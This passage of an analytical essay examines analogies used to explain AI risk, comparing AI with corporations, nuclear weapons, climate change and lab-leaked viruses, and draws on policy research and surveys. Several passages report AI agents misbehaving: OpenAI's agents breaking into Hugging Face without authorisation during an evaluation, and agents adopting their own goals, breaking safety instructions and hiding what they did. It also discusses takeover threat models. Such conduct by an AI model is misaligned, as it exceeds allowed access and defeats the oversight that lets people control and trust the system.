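The Twitter dispute about corporations shows how much this can change what people argue about. LeCun had written that, at worst, people would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. One commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* suggested that the key disagreement was about how much warning people would get, and how reliably an institution such as Meta would stop building AI if it could not make it safe, rather than about corporate law. The question about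 warning belongs to the fourth claim, and the one about institutions to the fifth. People can discuss both without deciding whether an AI system is like the East India Company, and a sceptic and a worried person could each say what evidence they would accept.

Sometimes the two sides are addressing different claims. One person says that AI without the right safeguards might destroy us, and another replies that nobody would be stupid enough to build it without safeguards. Both think safeguards are necessary, but they disagree about whether developers will have working ones in time, and another comparison won't reveal that. *Munk AI debate* looks for this kind of misunderstanding in a public debate in which Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. It lists five ways in which the two sides talked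 past each other before turning to their underlying beliefs.

It also helps to ask whether a comparison is meant to describe AI or to test the form of an argument. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* discusses a comparison with climate change that does the latter. Some people argue that because AI is already doing harm, worries about a future catastrophe must be mistaken. The comparison applies the same reasoning to climate change, which already contributes to wildfires, though nobody would conclude from the wildfires that future famine is impossible. A commenter, Eugene Norman, rejected the comparison, arguing that future climate change is more of the same, while today's narrow AI is not certain to lead to superintelligence.

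Norman was disputing the first claim. The comparison had shown only that a particular inference is invalid, which would be true even if superintelligence were impossible. The two could have quickly agreed on that and spent the rest of the conversation on whether narrow AI leads to something more general.

Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee and someone who compares it to a retriever can agree that some animals stay friendly and others don't, and that people bred retrievers for friendliness. They still have to settle the second claim, which is about whether training reliably gives an AI system the goals its developers want or only teaches it to behave well while the developers are watching. Researchers can test current systems for this and debate how far the results will apply to more capable ones.

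## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Governments prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons to any other. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks it has prevailed over at least fifty alternatives, and finds it throughout official rhetoric, policy debates and the news. The comparison fits the claims about competition and collective action but not those about unintended goals or AI taking control, so it explains less than its popularity suggests.

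### What carries over from the bomb

Most adults already accept that nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day. A speaker who compares AI to them therefore doesn't need to argue that such dangerous technologies exist, but still has to argue that AI is one of them.

The comparison also conveys that some mistakes are irreversible. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists "one-way doors" for AI, including runaway automation and autonomous agents acting without alignment. Nuclear weapons illustrate this less well than they seem to, because people rebuilt Hiroshima, and only a full-scale nuclear war could do damage from which humanity never recovers. No such war has happened, so readers have to imagine the irreversible nuclear disaster as well as the AI one.

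The analogy works better for dual use. The physics behind nuclear bombs is also used in power stations, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that an AI system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This comparison is useful for answering people who think a technology must be either good or bad.

The comparison also draws on the scientists who foresaw nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, retells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Some of the best-known warnings came late. Scientists who had built the first bombs founded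 what is now the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima.

### Hinton's "we all lose"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In a CNN interview that May, which BigDATAwire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says* (2023) reports, he said, "If there's a nuclear war, we all lose." He thought the same was true of AI taking over, and that China and the United States should therefore be able to reach an agreement.

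In Hinton's analogy, an AI takeover corresponds to nuclear war, and the two governments are the same in both cases. Both governments would hate either outcome, so both have a reason to prevent it. Hinton was not claiming that AI resembles a warhead in any other respect, so the objection that AI has no blast radius does not affect his argument.

A better reply is that the two governments may not see themselves as being in the same boat. Each knows that a nuclear war would ruin it. A race to superintelligence looks equally ruinous only to a government that expects to lose control of what it builds. Suppose a government is sure it would finish first. Let $V$ be the value to it of a superintelligence it controls, $L$ the cost of losing control and $q$ its estimate of the chance of that happening, and let an agreed halt be worth zero. It will prefer to race if

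$$(1-q)V - qL > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

With invented values of $V = 10$ and $L = 90$, the threshold is 0.1. A government that puts the risk at 5% would race, while one that puts it at 30% would want a treaty, even if they agree on how bad a takeover would be. Hinton's sentence holds for an all-out war between two nuclear powers because the chance of ruin is close to 1. For AI, it depends on an estimate of $q$, which can't be obtained from the comparison with nuclear weapons.

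Hinton gave part of the missing argument separately. He told CNN that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones, a claim that doesn't depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons. He also said he hadn't signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research because people in China wouldn't stop if Americans did, and because it is very hard to verify whether anyone has stopped. Even when a shared interest makes an agreement worthwhile, each side must be able to check that the other is keeping it.

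The same point can be made without mentioning nuclear weapons. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported, Hinton said that everyone would suffer if AI took over. This version is less memorable, but it directly states the claim a sceptic would want to discuss.

### The 2023 statement ranks AI and doesn't describe it

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The organisers explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a very short statement would open up discussion and show how many others shared the concern.

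The word "alongside" places extinction risk from AI on a list of priorities. A doctor can likewise rank heart disease alongside cancer without thinking that the two work the same way. The signatories agreed that extinction from AI is a serious enough possibility to belong on the list, but they did not endorse any view about how it would happen or which nuclear policy to copy. The statement contains no mapping, as the first section uses the term, so a disanalogy between AI and nuclear weapons does not undermine it.

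The claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons came from the material around the extinction statement. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, Hendrycks, who directs the centre, said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed, and that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each of these analogies needs its own defence. The trade press then further blurred the difference between the statement and the analogies. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) asked whether AI was a threat "along the lines of nuclear war and pandemics" and reported that the signatories wanted it treated as such a threat.

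Survey results can be misread in the same way. BigDATAwire reported that more than a third of AI researchers in a poll thought AI "on par with" the use of nuclear weapons. In the poll, 36% of researchers in natural language processing thought that artificial general intelligence could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". They were using nuclear war to describe the size of the catastrophe, much as people describe an asteroid's impact in megatons.

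Someone who quotes the 2023 statement can avoid the confusion by adding a sentence such as "They were saying how seriously to take the risk, not that AI is like a bomb." As testimony, the statement can persuade a listener that informed people are worried, but it doesn't include their reasons.

### Where the bomb is a poor guide

A warhead stays where its owners put it until a person decides to use it. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons therefore leads listeners to ask who has the technology and whether they can be trusted, and draws attention away from the possibility that the technology itself might act against everybody. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that Bengio called autonomous action the central threat in a September 2026 interview with the news agency. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform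 Hugging Face without authorisation. Bengio also used the nuclear comparison in the interview, but he sensibly limited it to politics, calling AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge."

Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can release a powerful model with comparably little to stop them. She thinks the comparison usefully highlights the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But her comparison concerns misuse. Unlike a missile launch, releasing a model gives the public access to the technology, and the harm comes later, when other people use it for malicious ends.

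AI also has far more uses than a bomb, and companies rather than governments build it. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. They also explain that AI is harder to control because it has no clear line between peaceful and harmful use. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so nuclear inspectors know which activities to look for. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls AI policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, largely because AI is a general-purpose technology.

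Software is also harder to monitor than reactors and centrifuges, which spies and satellites can often spot. Anyone with an openly released model can copy it and remove its safeguards with a little more training. Chips are the main exception, because advanced AI needs a great many of them and few companies can make them. Klyman and Piliero therefore count dependence on scarce physical inputs as a real similarity between AI and nuclear weapons.

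Finally, nuclear governance followed the bombing of Hiroshima, which nobody could deny. AI has had no comparable event, and governments still disagree about whether it is dangerous at all. Two days before RTL Today's article appeared, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and the next day Bengio was calling for treaties. Hendrycks's remark about nuclear scientists allows for this difference by comparing AI with the years before the bomb, since in 1939 a few physicists were also asking governments to act on a forecast.

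### Hatz's case for a comparison that doesn't fit

Many critics treat these differences as reasons to drop the comparison. Sophia Hatz argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that these critics misunderstand its purpose. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history.

She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, using nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" together with "artificial intelligence". She then checked titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Works had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or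 only called for existing treaties to cover AI.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas.

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret had at best limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord pointed to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a reason not to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, since a leading team's ideas would leak and its rivals would be close behind.
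- **International security.** Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Most of these works discuss inspection, and many take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model.
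- **Domestic safety regulation.** Here the source is usually the nuclear power industry, with its licences, liability rules and incident reports.

Hatz identifies three uses for the comparison that don't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. First, it provides a vocabulary. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. Second, it offers cautionary lessons, including some about nuclear policies that would not work for AI. Third, it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control.

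Hatz's argument is convincing about the cautionary lessons. If somebody proposes copying a nuclear agency, it is useful to learn exactly why the copy would fail. But her selection rules favour her conclusion. She left out works that discuss the analogy without a detailed nuclear case, so she mostly reviewed scholars who had already found nuclear history worth studying. Her three uses describe what those scholars do with that history. She didn't measure whether their recommendations were better than those of scholars who started from aviation or finance. Hatz also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the nuclear age is a single case. Eighty years without a nuclear war might reflect good policy or good luck, and there is no second Cold War to compare it with.

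### Does any of this help a lay audience?

Hatz was writing about research, and her three uses do not transfer equally well to a public talk.

The vocabulary of nuclear deterrence mostly helps people who already know it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) justifies its reliance on nuclear history partly by the "shared intuitions" that deterrence concepts offer "within the AI community". A general audience may recognise the phrase "mutual assured destruction", but few people could list the conditions under which it keeps the peace, so a speaker would have to explain deterrence before using it to explain AI.

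Wertsch (2025), in *Nuclear fear and anxiety*, argues that film and television have done more than public campaigns to shape how people imagine nuclear war. He groups the stories by their endings: destruction followed by judgement and renewal, human extinction, or permanent collapse of society. None of these endings shows humanity surviving in reasonable comfort but no longer in charge. Nuclear imagery therefore suits discussions of extinction, but it may mislead listeners when the subject is permanent loss of control. Its force also varies with the news. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, traffic to NUKEMAP, a website that shows what a bomb would do to a chosen place, rose to 20 times its normal level and later fell.

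The comparison can also cause a simpler confusion, because many people who hear "AI" and "nuclear" together will think of a computer launching missiles. That is a real policy worry, but a different subject. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* links it to the decision to move the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic measure of danger, to 85 seconds to midnight. Speakers can prevent the confusion by saying early on that they are not talking about AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

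Cautionary lessons from nuclear history can work if the speaker tells the story, since few listeners will know it. Two sentences may be enough: "In 1946 the United States offered to put the bomb under international control. The Soviet Union refused, because it thought the plan would lock in America's lead." The speaker can then easily state the moral for AI, and listeners can disagree with it.

Widening the range of options is probably the use best suited to the public. A single counterexample refutes the belief that governments could never agree to limit a powerful technology, and nuclear treaties provide several. The comparison doesn't need to be close, because the point is only that such agreements are possible. Nobody in Hatz's review tested any of these uses on listeners, so this ranking is a judgement.

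### "Nuclear" names at least five comparisons

Hatz notes that the nuclear analogy is "not monolithic". Two people who compare AI to nuclear weapons may have different decades in mind and want opposite policies.

| Source | What happened | Response it suggests | A difference that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The United States secretly built the first atomic bombs | Spend heavily and get there first | The first builder of a superintelligence might not control it |
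| Arms race | Two superpowers built up arsenals for fear of each other | Keep pace, or negotiate limits | Most uses of AI are not military |
| Baruch Plan | The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the plan failed | Give the most dangerous work to one international body | Private companies would have to give up their work too |
| IAEA | Inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons | Inspect, and share the benefits | Inspectors can't weigh or count software |
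| Reactor safety | Regulators license plants and investigate accidents | Make developers prove safety first | Nobody has operating records for systems far beyond today's |

Headlines that compare AI regulation with nuclear weapons regulation rarely specify what kind of regulation is proposed. For example, a reader who saw only the Digital Journal headline *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) might picture a treaty, a team of inspectors or a ban.

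The Baruch Plan is the boldest of the five. It grew out of the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report and would have given an international organisation control of raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Hatz recounts several explanations for its failure, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and excessive secrecy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, contrast it with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in their view became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like. If they are right, both sides must feel the shared interest Hinton describes before it can lead to a treaty.

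The IAEA is more popular as a model, perhaps because it is an existing agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all pointed to it. Supporters of the model want an agency that would set standards, carry out inspections and help countries use AI safely. According to Hatz, most studies of the idea also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, AI changes faster than an international agency can respond, and private firms do most AI development.

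Verification is the hardest part, and researchers disagree about how hard. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states checked nuclear arms agreements, argues that verification for AI might become no harder than what inspectors have handled before, provided they concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they note that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation and so are harder to detect. They add that hardware controls may come too late once somebody has released a trained model. A speaker who proposes "an IAEA for AI" should be ready to explain what its inspectors would check.

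Comparing AI with nuclear reactors is much less dramatic than comparing it with nuclear weapons, because the audience doesn't have to imagine a nuclear explosion. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, Bengio called for frontier AI to need a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, and would have to carry liability insurance. The reactor comparison therefore also places the burden of proof on the developer, which the weapons comparison does not.

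Comparing AI with nuclear reactors makes the danger look smaller than Bengio thinks it is, because a reactor accident can ruin a region but not end humanity. Licensing also presupposes agreement on how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how early analyses of nuclear systems established such thresholds, and argues that AI has none. It accuses AI companies and safety organisations of instead using risk tolerances skewed by talk of an arms race and of "speculative" existential risks. People who warn about extinction will reject the claim that talk of existential risk has skewed these tolerances, but they have the same reason as everyone else to want the threshold set in public.

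### How the Manhattan Project becomes an argument for racing

Many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons want to encourage caution, but officials often use the comparison to argue for developing AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes. The Department of Energy later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", which Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes as typical of the administration's nuclear metaphors.

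Americans remember the Manhattan Project as a race against Nazi Germany that the right side won. People who compare AI to it will naturally assume that AI also involves a rival, urgency and a prize for coming first. Telling them that "AI is as dangerous as the bomb" may therefore give them a reason to build it faster, independently of the wider appeal of race talk in politics.

The United States gained an advantage by building the bomb first because the bomb did nothing until Americans used it. But if a superintelligence pursued goals of its own, the winner of the race could end up with no more control than the loser. Anyone who thinks AI will stay under its maker's control can still reasonably conclude from the nuclear case that building it first would bring an advantage. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will have unintended goals, and the Manhattan Project does not help answer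 that.

An op-ed in Common Dreams, by contrast, treats the Manhattan Project as a warning, because fear of a German bomb justified the work even as that threat faded. Germany had surrendered before the first test in July 1945. Critics of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in science, also object to its borrowing the Manhattan Project's prestige. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* notes that the Manhattan Project produced a government-owned bomb during a war Congress had declared, whereas the Genesis Mission relies on private partners whose commercial terms are not yet settled.

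The term "arms race" is easier to challenge. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole does not count as one, since AI is not a specific weapon, though military uses of AI could produce an arms race. In his speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio accepted that companies are racing but denied that they have to. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, and he called it one that everyone loses. He made the same point as Hinton and concluded from it that participants can stop.

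### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Stanford security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that speakers should compare AI to nuclear winter rather than to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. Equating AI with the immediate effects, they say, revives the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and people starve in countries that no bomb hit. The researchers argue that AI likewise disrupts connected systems in ways that are hard to predict, and they cite disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media as disruptions already under way.

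Nuclear winter is useful for explaining gradual or indirect harm because listeners don't have to imagine a single moment when everything ends, and nobody in the story has to intend the worst of the damage. It also illustrates shared interest better than Hinton's comparison with nuclear war, in which the attacker loses because the victim fires back. A severe nuclear winter could starve the attacker even if the victim never fires, which is closer to the worry that whoever builds an uncontrolled AI will suffer along with everyone else.

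Nuclear winter is no better than nuclear war at explaining how an AI system could take control, because soot has no goals and can't resist attempts to clear it. The comparison's original examples concern damage to public life today, so anyone who uses it to explain extinction is using it for a purpose its authors didn't intend. The science of nuclear winter is also contested. *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023) starts from "legitimate scientific uncertainty" about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and describes the US government as having ignored the scientists who call it a dire threat. A sceptical listener could accept the comparison and conclude that both risks are exaggerated.

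## Comparing AI with climate change and pandemics

Climate change illustrates the part of the AI risk argument in which ordinary businesses endanger everyone else by doing what businesses normally do. It builds up as people drive to work and companies sell them fuel, though hardly anyone involved wants the planet to warm. Weapons are a poor analogy for this part of the argument because a disaster like nuclear winter starts with someone's decision to fire missiles.

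### What carries over from climate change

An oil company keeps the revenue from the oil it sells, but the resulting warming affects the whole world. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a deal an externality. A company that builds a powerful AI system similarly earns the profits if all goes well, but if the system escapes control, the victims include people who never used it. The company's staff would also die in an extinction, so they have a stronger personal reason for caution than an oil executive has. But someone who weighs only their own life against a large reward will accept more risk than someone who also counts eight billion other lives.

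GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* warns that AI companies could try to play down the dangers of AI, as the fossil fuel industry did with global warming. It summarises a 2022 book chapter by Seth Baum and colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). The parallel is loose so far, because several heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which is hard to imagine from an oil company. But a company can warn about a danger in general and still lobby against a particular law. The chapter also concludes that efforts to reduce a global risk often depend on support from people who stand to lose by them. A speaker who uses the climate comparison should therefore be ready to say who would lose from limits on AI and why they might agree anyway.

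Both problems call for international agreement. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever somebody emits it, and an AI system that escapes control could reach any country with an internet connection. The agreements would work differently, though. If countries responsible for 80% of emissions stop emitting, they remove 80% of future emissions. An agreement covering 80% of AI developers might achieve much less. Suppose each of $n$ developers has the same independent chance $p$ of building a system that permanently escapes control. The chance that at least one of them does so is

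$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With ten developers and an invented $p$ of 5%, the total risk is about 40%, and it falls to about 10% if eight of them stop. With $p$ at 50%, it falls only from 99.9% to 75%. People who think any superintelligence would probably escape control therefore need nearly every developer to sign, while those who think each project is fairly safe can expect a partial agreement to work about as well as it does for emissions.

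### An "IPCC for AI"

Some people who compare AI with climate change are thinking of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the IPCC's process in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. This process gives the findings political weight, but each cycle takes six to seven years.

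In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which works faster than the IPCC. Its 40 experts must report every year and can publish short briefs in between. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that rate held for a six-year IPCC cycle, complexity would double 10 to 18 times, which is at least a thousandfold increase.

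Oweke notes that the short briefs, which are quicker to produce, receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel's independence from governments protects it from pressure but also makes its findings easier for a government to disown. Four of its 40 members work mainly for American technology companies. A speaker who uses the phrase "an IPCC for AI" should say whether it means a slow body whose conclusions governments have approved or a faster one without that approval.

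### Where the climate comparison fails

Thermometers record global warming, and scientists know what causes it. According to the book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, climate scientists agree that the climate is changing but still disagree about how fast and how far it will change. The chapter quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says she knows exactly which physical laws every air molecule must obey, but that human beings have no equivalent laws. Trained AI systems have none either. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that AI capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

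Climate scientists agree on what causes global warming, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about how likely we are to lose control of AI. This difference matters most when someone says "listen to the scientists, as we should have done on climate". The climate case shows that experts can be right about a danger years before most people notice it, but it can't show that the experts who are worried about AI are right.

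Climate change is also a poor analogy for extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 per century, the same as for nuclear war. A listener may reasonably think that climate change will be terrible but humanity will survive it, and assume that the speaker means the same about AI. Like nuclear winter, climate change is a better analogy for gradual harm, such as a slow loss of control.

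### Did the greenhouse metaphor change public opinion?

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, tells the history of climate change as a success story, which seems encouraging for anyone looking for the right metaphor for AI. In 1787 the naturalist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure carried a wooden box with a glass lid up Mont Blanc, left it in the snow and found that the inside became scorching hot. In 1824 Joseph Fourier concluded that the atmosphere traps heat in much the same way. The public took little interest for another century and a half. On 23 June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen described the greenhouse effect to the US Senate, and according to Stone, the metaphor finally let people understand what was happening.

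Axios' *Deep Dive* (2018) quotes Hansen as saying, "The greenhouse effect has been detected, and it is changing our climate now." The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. The news site Grist reports that surveys in the following months found that 68% of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981. It also counts 32 climate-related bills in Congress by the end of that year.

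These figures don't show that the metaphor was responsible. The two surveys are seven years apart, and Cambridge Reports polls had already found awareness rising by 1986. The phrase was also already in use, so if it had been enough on its own, awareness should have risen sooner. The 1981 pollsters asked about the "greenhouse effect" by name, according to the American Institute of Physics' history of the subject, and *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* cites a 1987 Senate committee hearing called "Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change".

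By June 1988, the United States was also in a drought and a heat wave, although Hansen said that global warming couldn't be blamed for them, as the Associated Press reported at the time. His message was also stronger. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, told senators that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that he could link this to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence. The communication scholar Richard Besel, cited in *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, observed that Hansen spoke more simply in 1988 than in his 1986 and 1987 appearances, talking less about methods and concentrating on results.

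People can also know a phrase without understanding it. Newspapers mentioned greenhouse gases in four out of ten articles on climate change but rarely explained the greenhouse effect, according to teaching material from the Open University. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* reports that eight in ten people in Spain think the hole in the ozone layer is the key physical cause of climate change. The greenhouse metaphor itself may mislead. NCSE's *Misconception Monday*, written for science teachers, calls the greenhouse model convenient but scientifically flawed. A real greenhouse stays warm mainly because the glass stops warm air from rising away, whereas greenhouse gases absorb heat radiating from the ground and send some of it back down.

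*Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Stone's. It says the ozone hole became a public concern because people could grasp it through familiar images and felt in immediate danger, while climate change had neither advantage and stayed in "a public limbo". Both accounts treat metaphor as important but disagree about whether climate change ever had a good one. Settling this would have required giving similar audiences the same testimony with and without the word "greenhouse".

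More plausibly, people paid attention because Hansen, a government scientist, said during a very hot summer that a predicted danger had arrived. The nearest equivalent for AI is a report on an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio on the three conditions that researchers had warned about, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it: "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory." Like Hansen's statement, this tells people that a predicted danger has arrived, and it does so without a metaphor. But Hansen could also point to a mechanism by which the warming would continue, whereas the panel's brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

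### Borrowing trust from climate scientists

Someone who says that AI scientists are warning us just as climate scientists did may hope that listeners will extend their trust in climate scientists to AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir et al., 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) measured trust in both groups. National samples of American adults rated scientists on 13 items, from 1 to 5. About 1,500 people rated climate scientists in November 2023, and about 1,700 rated AI scientists in February 2025.

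| Item (higher scores are more favourable) | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 |
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.29 | 3.34 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, averaged over all items | 1.32 | 0.28 |

Climate scientists are trusted more than AI scientists, but much of that trust comes from liberals. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists, but only 2% for AI scientists. Comparing AI with climate change could therefore raise liberals' trust in AI warnings and lower conservatives' trust. It might also make AI a partisan issue. Dror Walter, the lead author, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had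 not become political in the United States, "at least not yet".

Nobody in the survey heard an analogy, so these drawbacks are reasonably inferred rather than measured. The answers also come from different dates, the latest of them 19 months before President Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes". People may since have divided along party lines even without the comparison to climate change.

The low scores for AI scientists may partly help someone who wants to warn about AI. Respondents were rating the field that builds these systems, and they marked it down most for causing unintended consequences. Many listeners may already be sympathetic to the idea that developers can produce something they didn't intend, although respondents could have been thinking of job losses or fake videos. A speaker who only wants to explain how outsiders can be harmed can avoid the political problem by describing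 a factory that pollutes a river.

### Fatalism

People who accept that climate change is serious may believe that it is too late to stop. Johnstone and Stickles call this doomism in *Navigating the climate change minefield*. They cite research in which more people opposed climate action because they thought it was hopeless than because they doubted the problem. They suspected that alarming metaphors might be making doomism worse, and tested this in a 2024 experiment.

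The participants were 1,542 Americans recruited online, all of whom said they believed in climate change. Each read a short news-style paragraph that called climate change a "cliff edge", a "minefield" or, in the control version, an "issue". Half of the metaphorical versions gave people a role ("we are driving the earth towards it") and half did not. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how urgent action was, how likely the United States was to avoid the worst and how much their own actions could help. The analysis covered the 1,201 who passed a reading check.

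Neither metaphor increased fatalism. The estimated chance that a participant would answer pessimistically about avoiding the worst was 66% in the control group, 59% for the cliff edge and 58% for the minefield. Only the difference between the minefield and the control was statistically significant. The wording made no clear difference to participants' sense of urgency, which 96% already rated as high, or to their belief in their own influence.

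Johnstone and Stickles conclude that a metaphor helps only when the text also shows people acting, but their figures support this less well than the paper suggests. The estimated chance of pessimism was 66% for the control, 54% for both versions with people in them, and lower still, at 27% and 48%, for the two versions without. They did not count the last two as reliably different from the control, but if 27% doesn't differ reliably from 66%, the figure must be either very imprecise or a mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the metaphors did no harm than that they need human agency to help.

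The experiment tested metaphors for climate change, and none of its participants read about AI. Its most useful finding for people who speak about AI may be how pessimistic the participants were. Although the study excluded climate sceptics, 58% of participants put the chance of avoiding the worst in the bottom half of the scale. If they hear that AI is like climate change, many may conclude that governments will fail to deal with AI too. Naming a specific action that a government could take on AI might help, though the experiment can't confirm this.

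### Laboratory viruses and early Covid

Pandemics develop much faster than climate change, and most people now remember one. But nobody creates a natural pandemic, so people who compare AI with disease often choose a virus from a laboratory. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn what might arise in nature. In this analogy, the scientists correspond to AI developers, the enhanced virus to a more capable model, the laboratory's containment to a company's safeguards, and a lab leak to a model escaping the company's control. Baum and colleagues treat the debate over this research, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, as examples of how disputes over a risky but useful technology can unfold.

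Comparing AI to a laboratory leak works well for explaining how experts can knowingly make something more dangerous for a promised benefit, while people outside the building share the risk if containment fails. The Hugging Face breach resembled such a leak because the agents got out of an evaluation. But the UN panel's more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, none of which a virus can do. The comparison also has political associations, because Americans still argue about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, an idea that has been more popular on the right.

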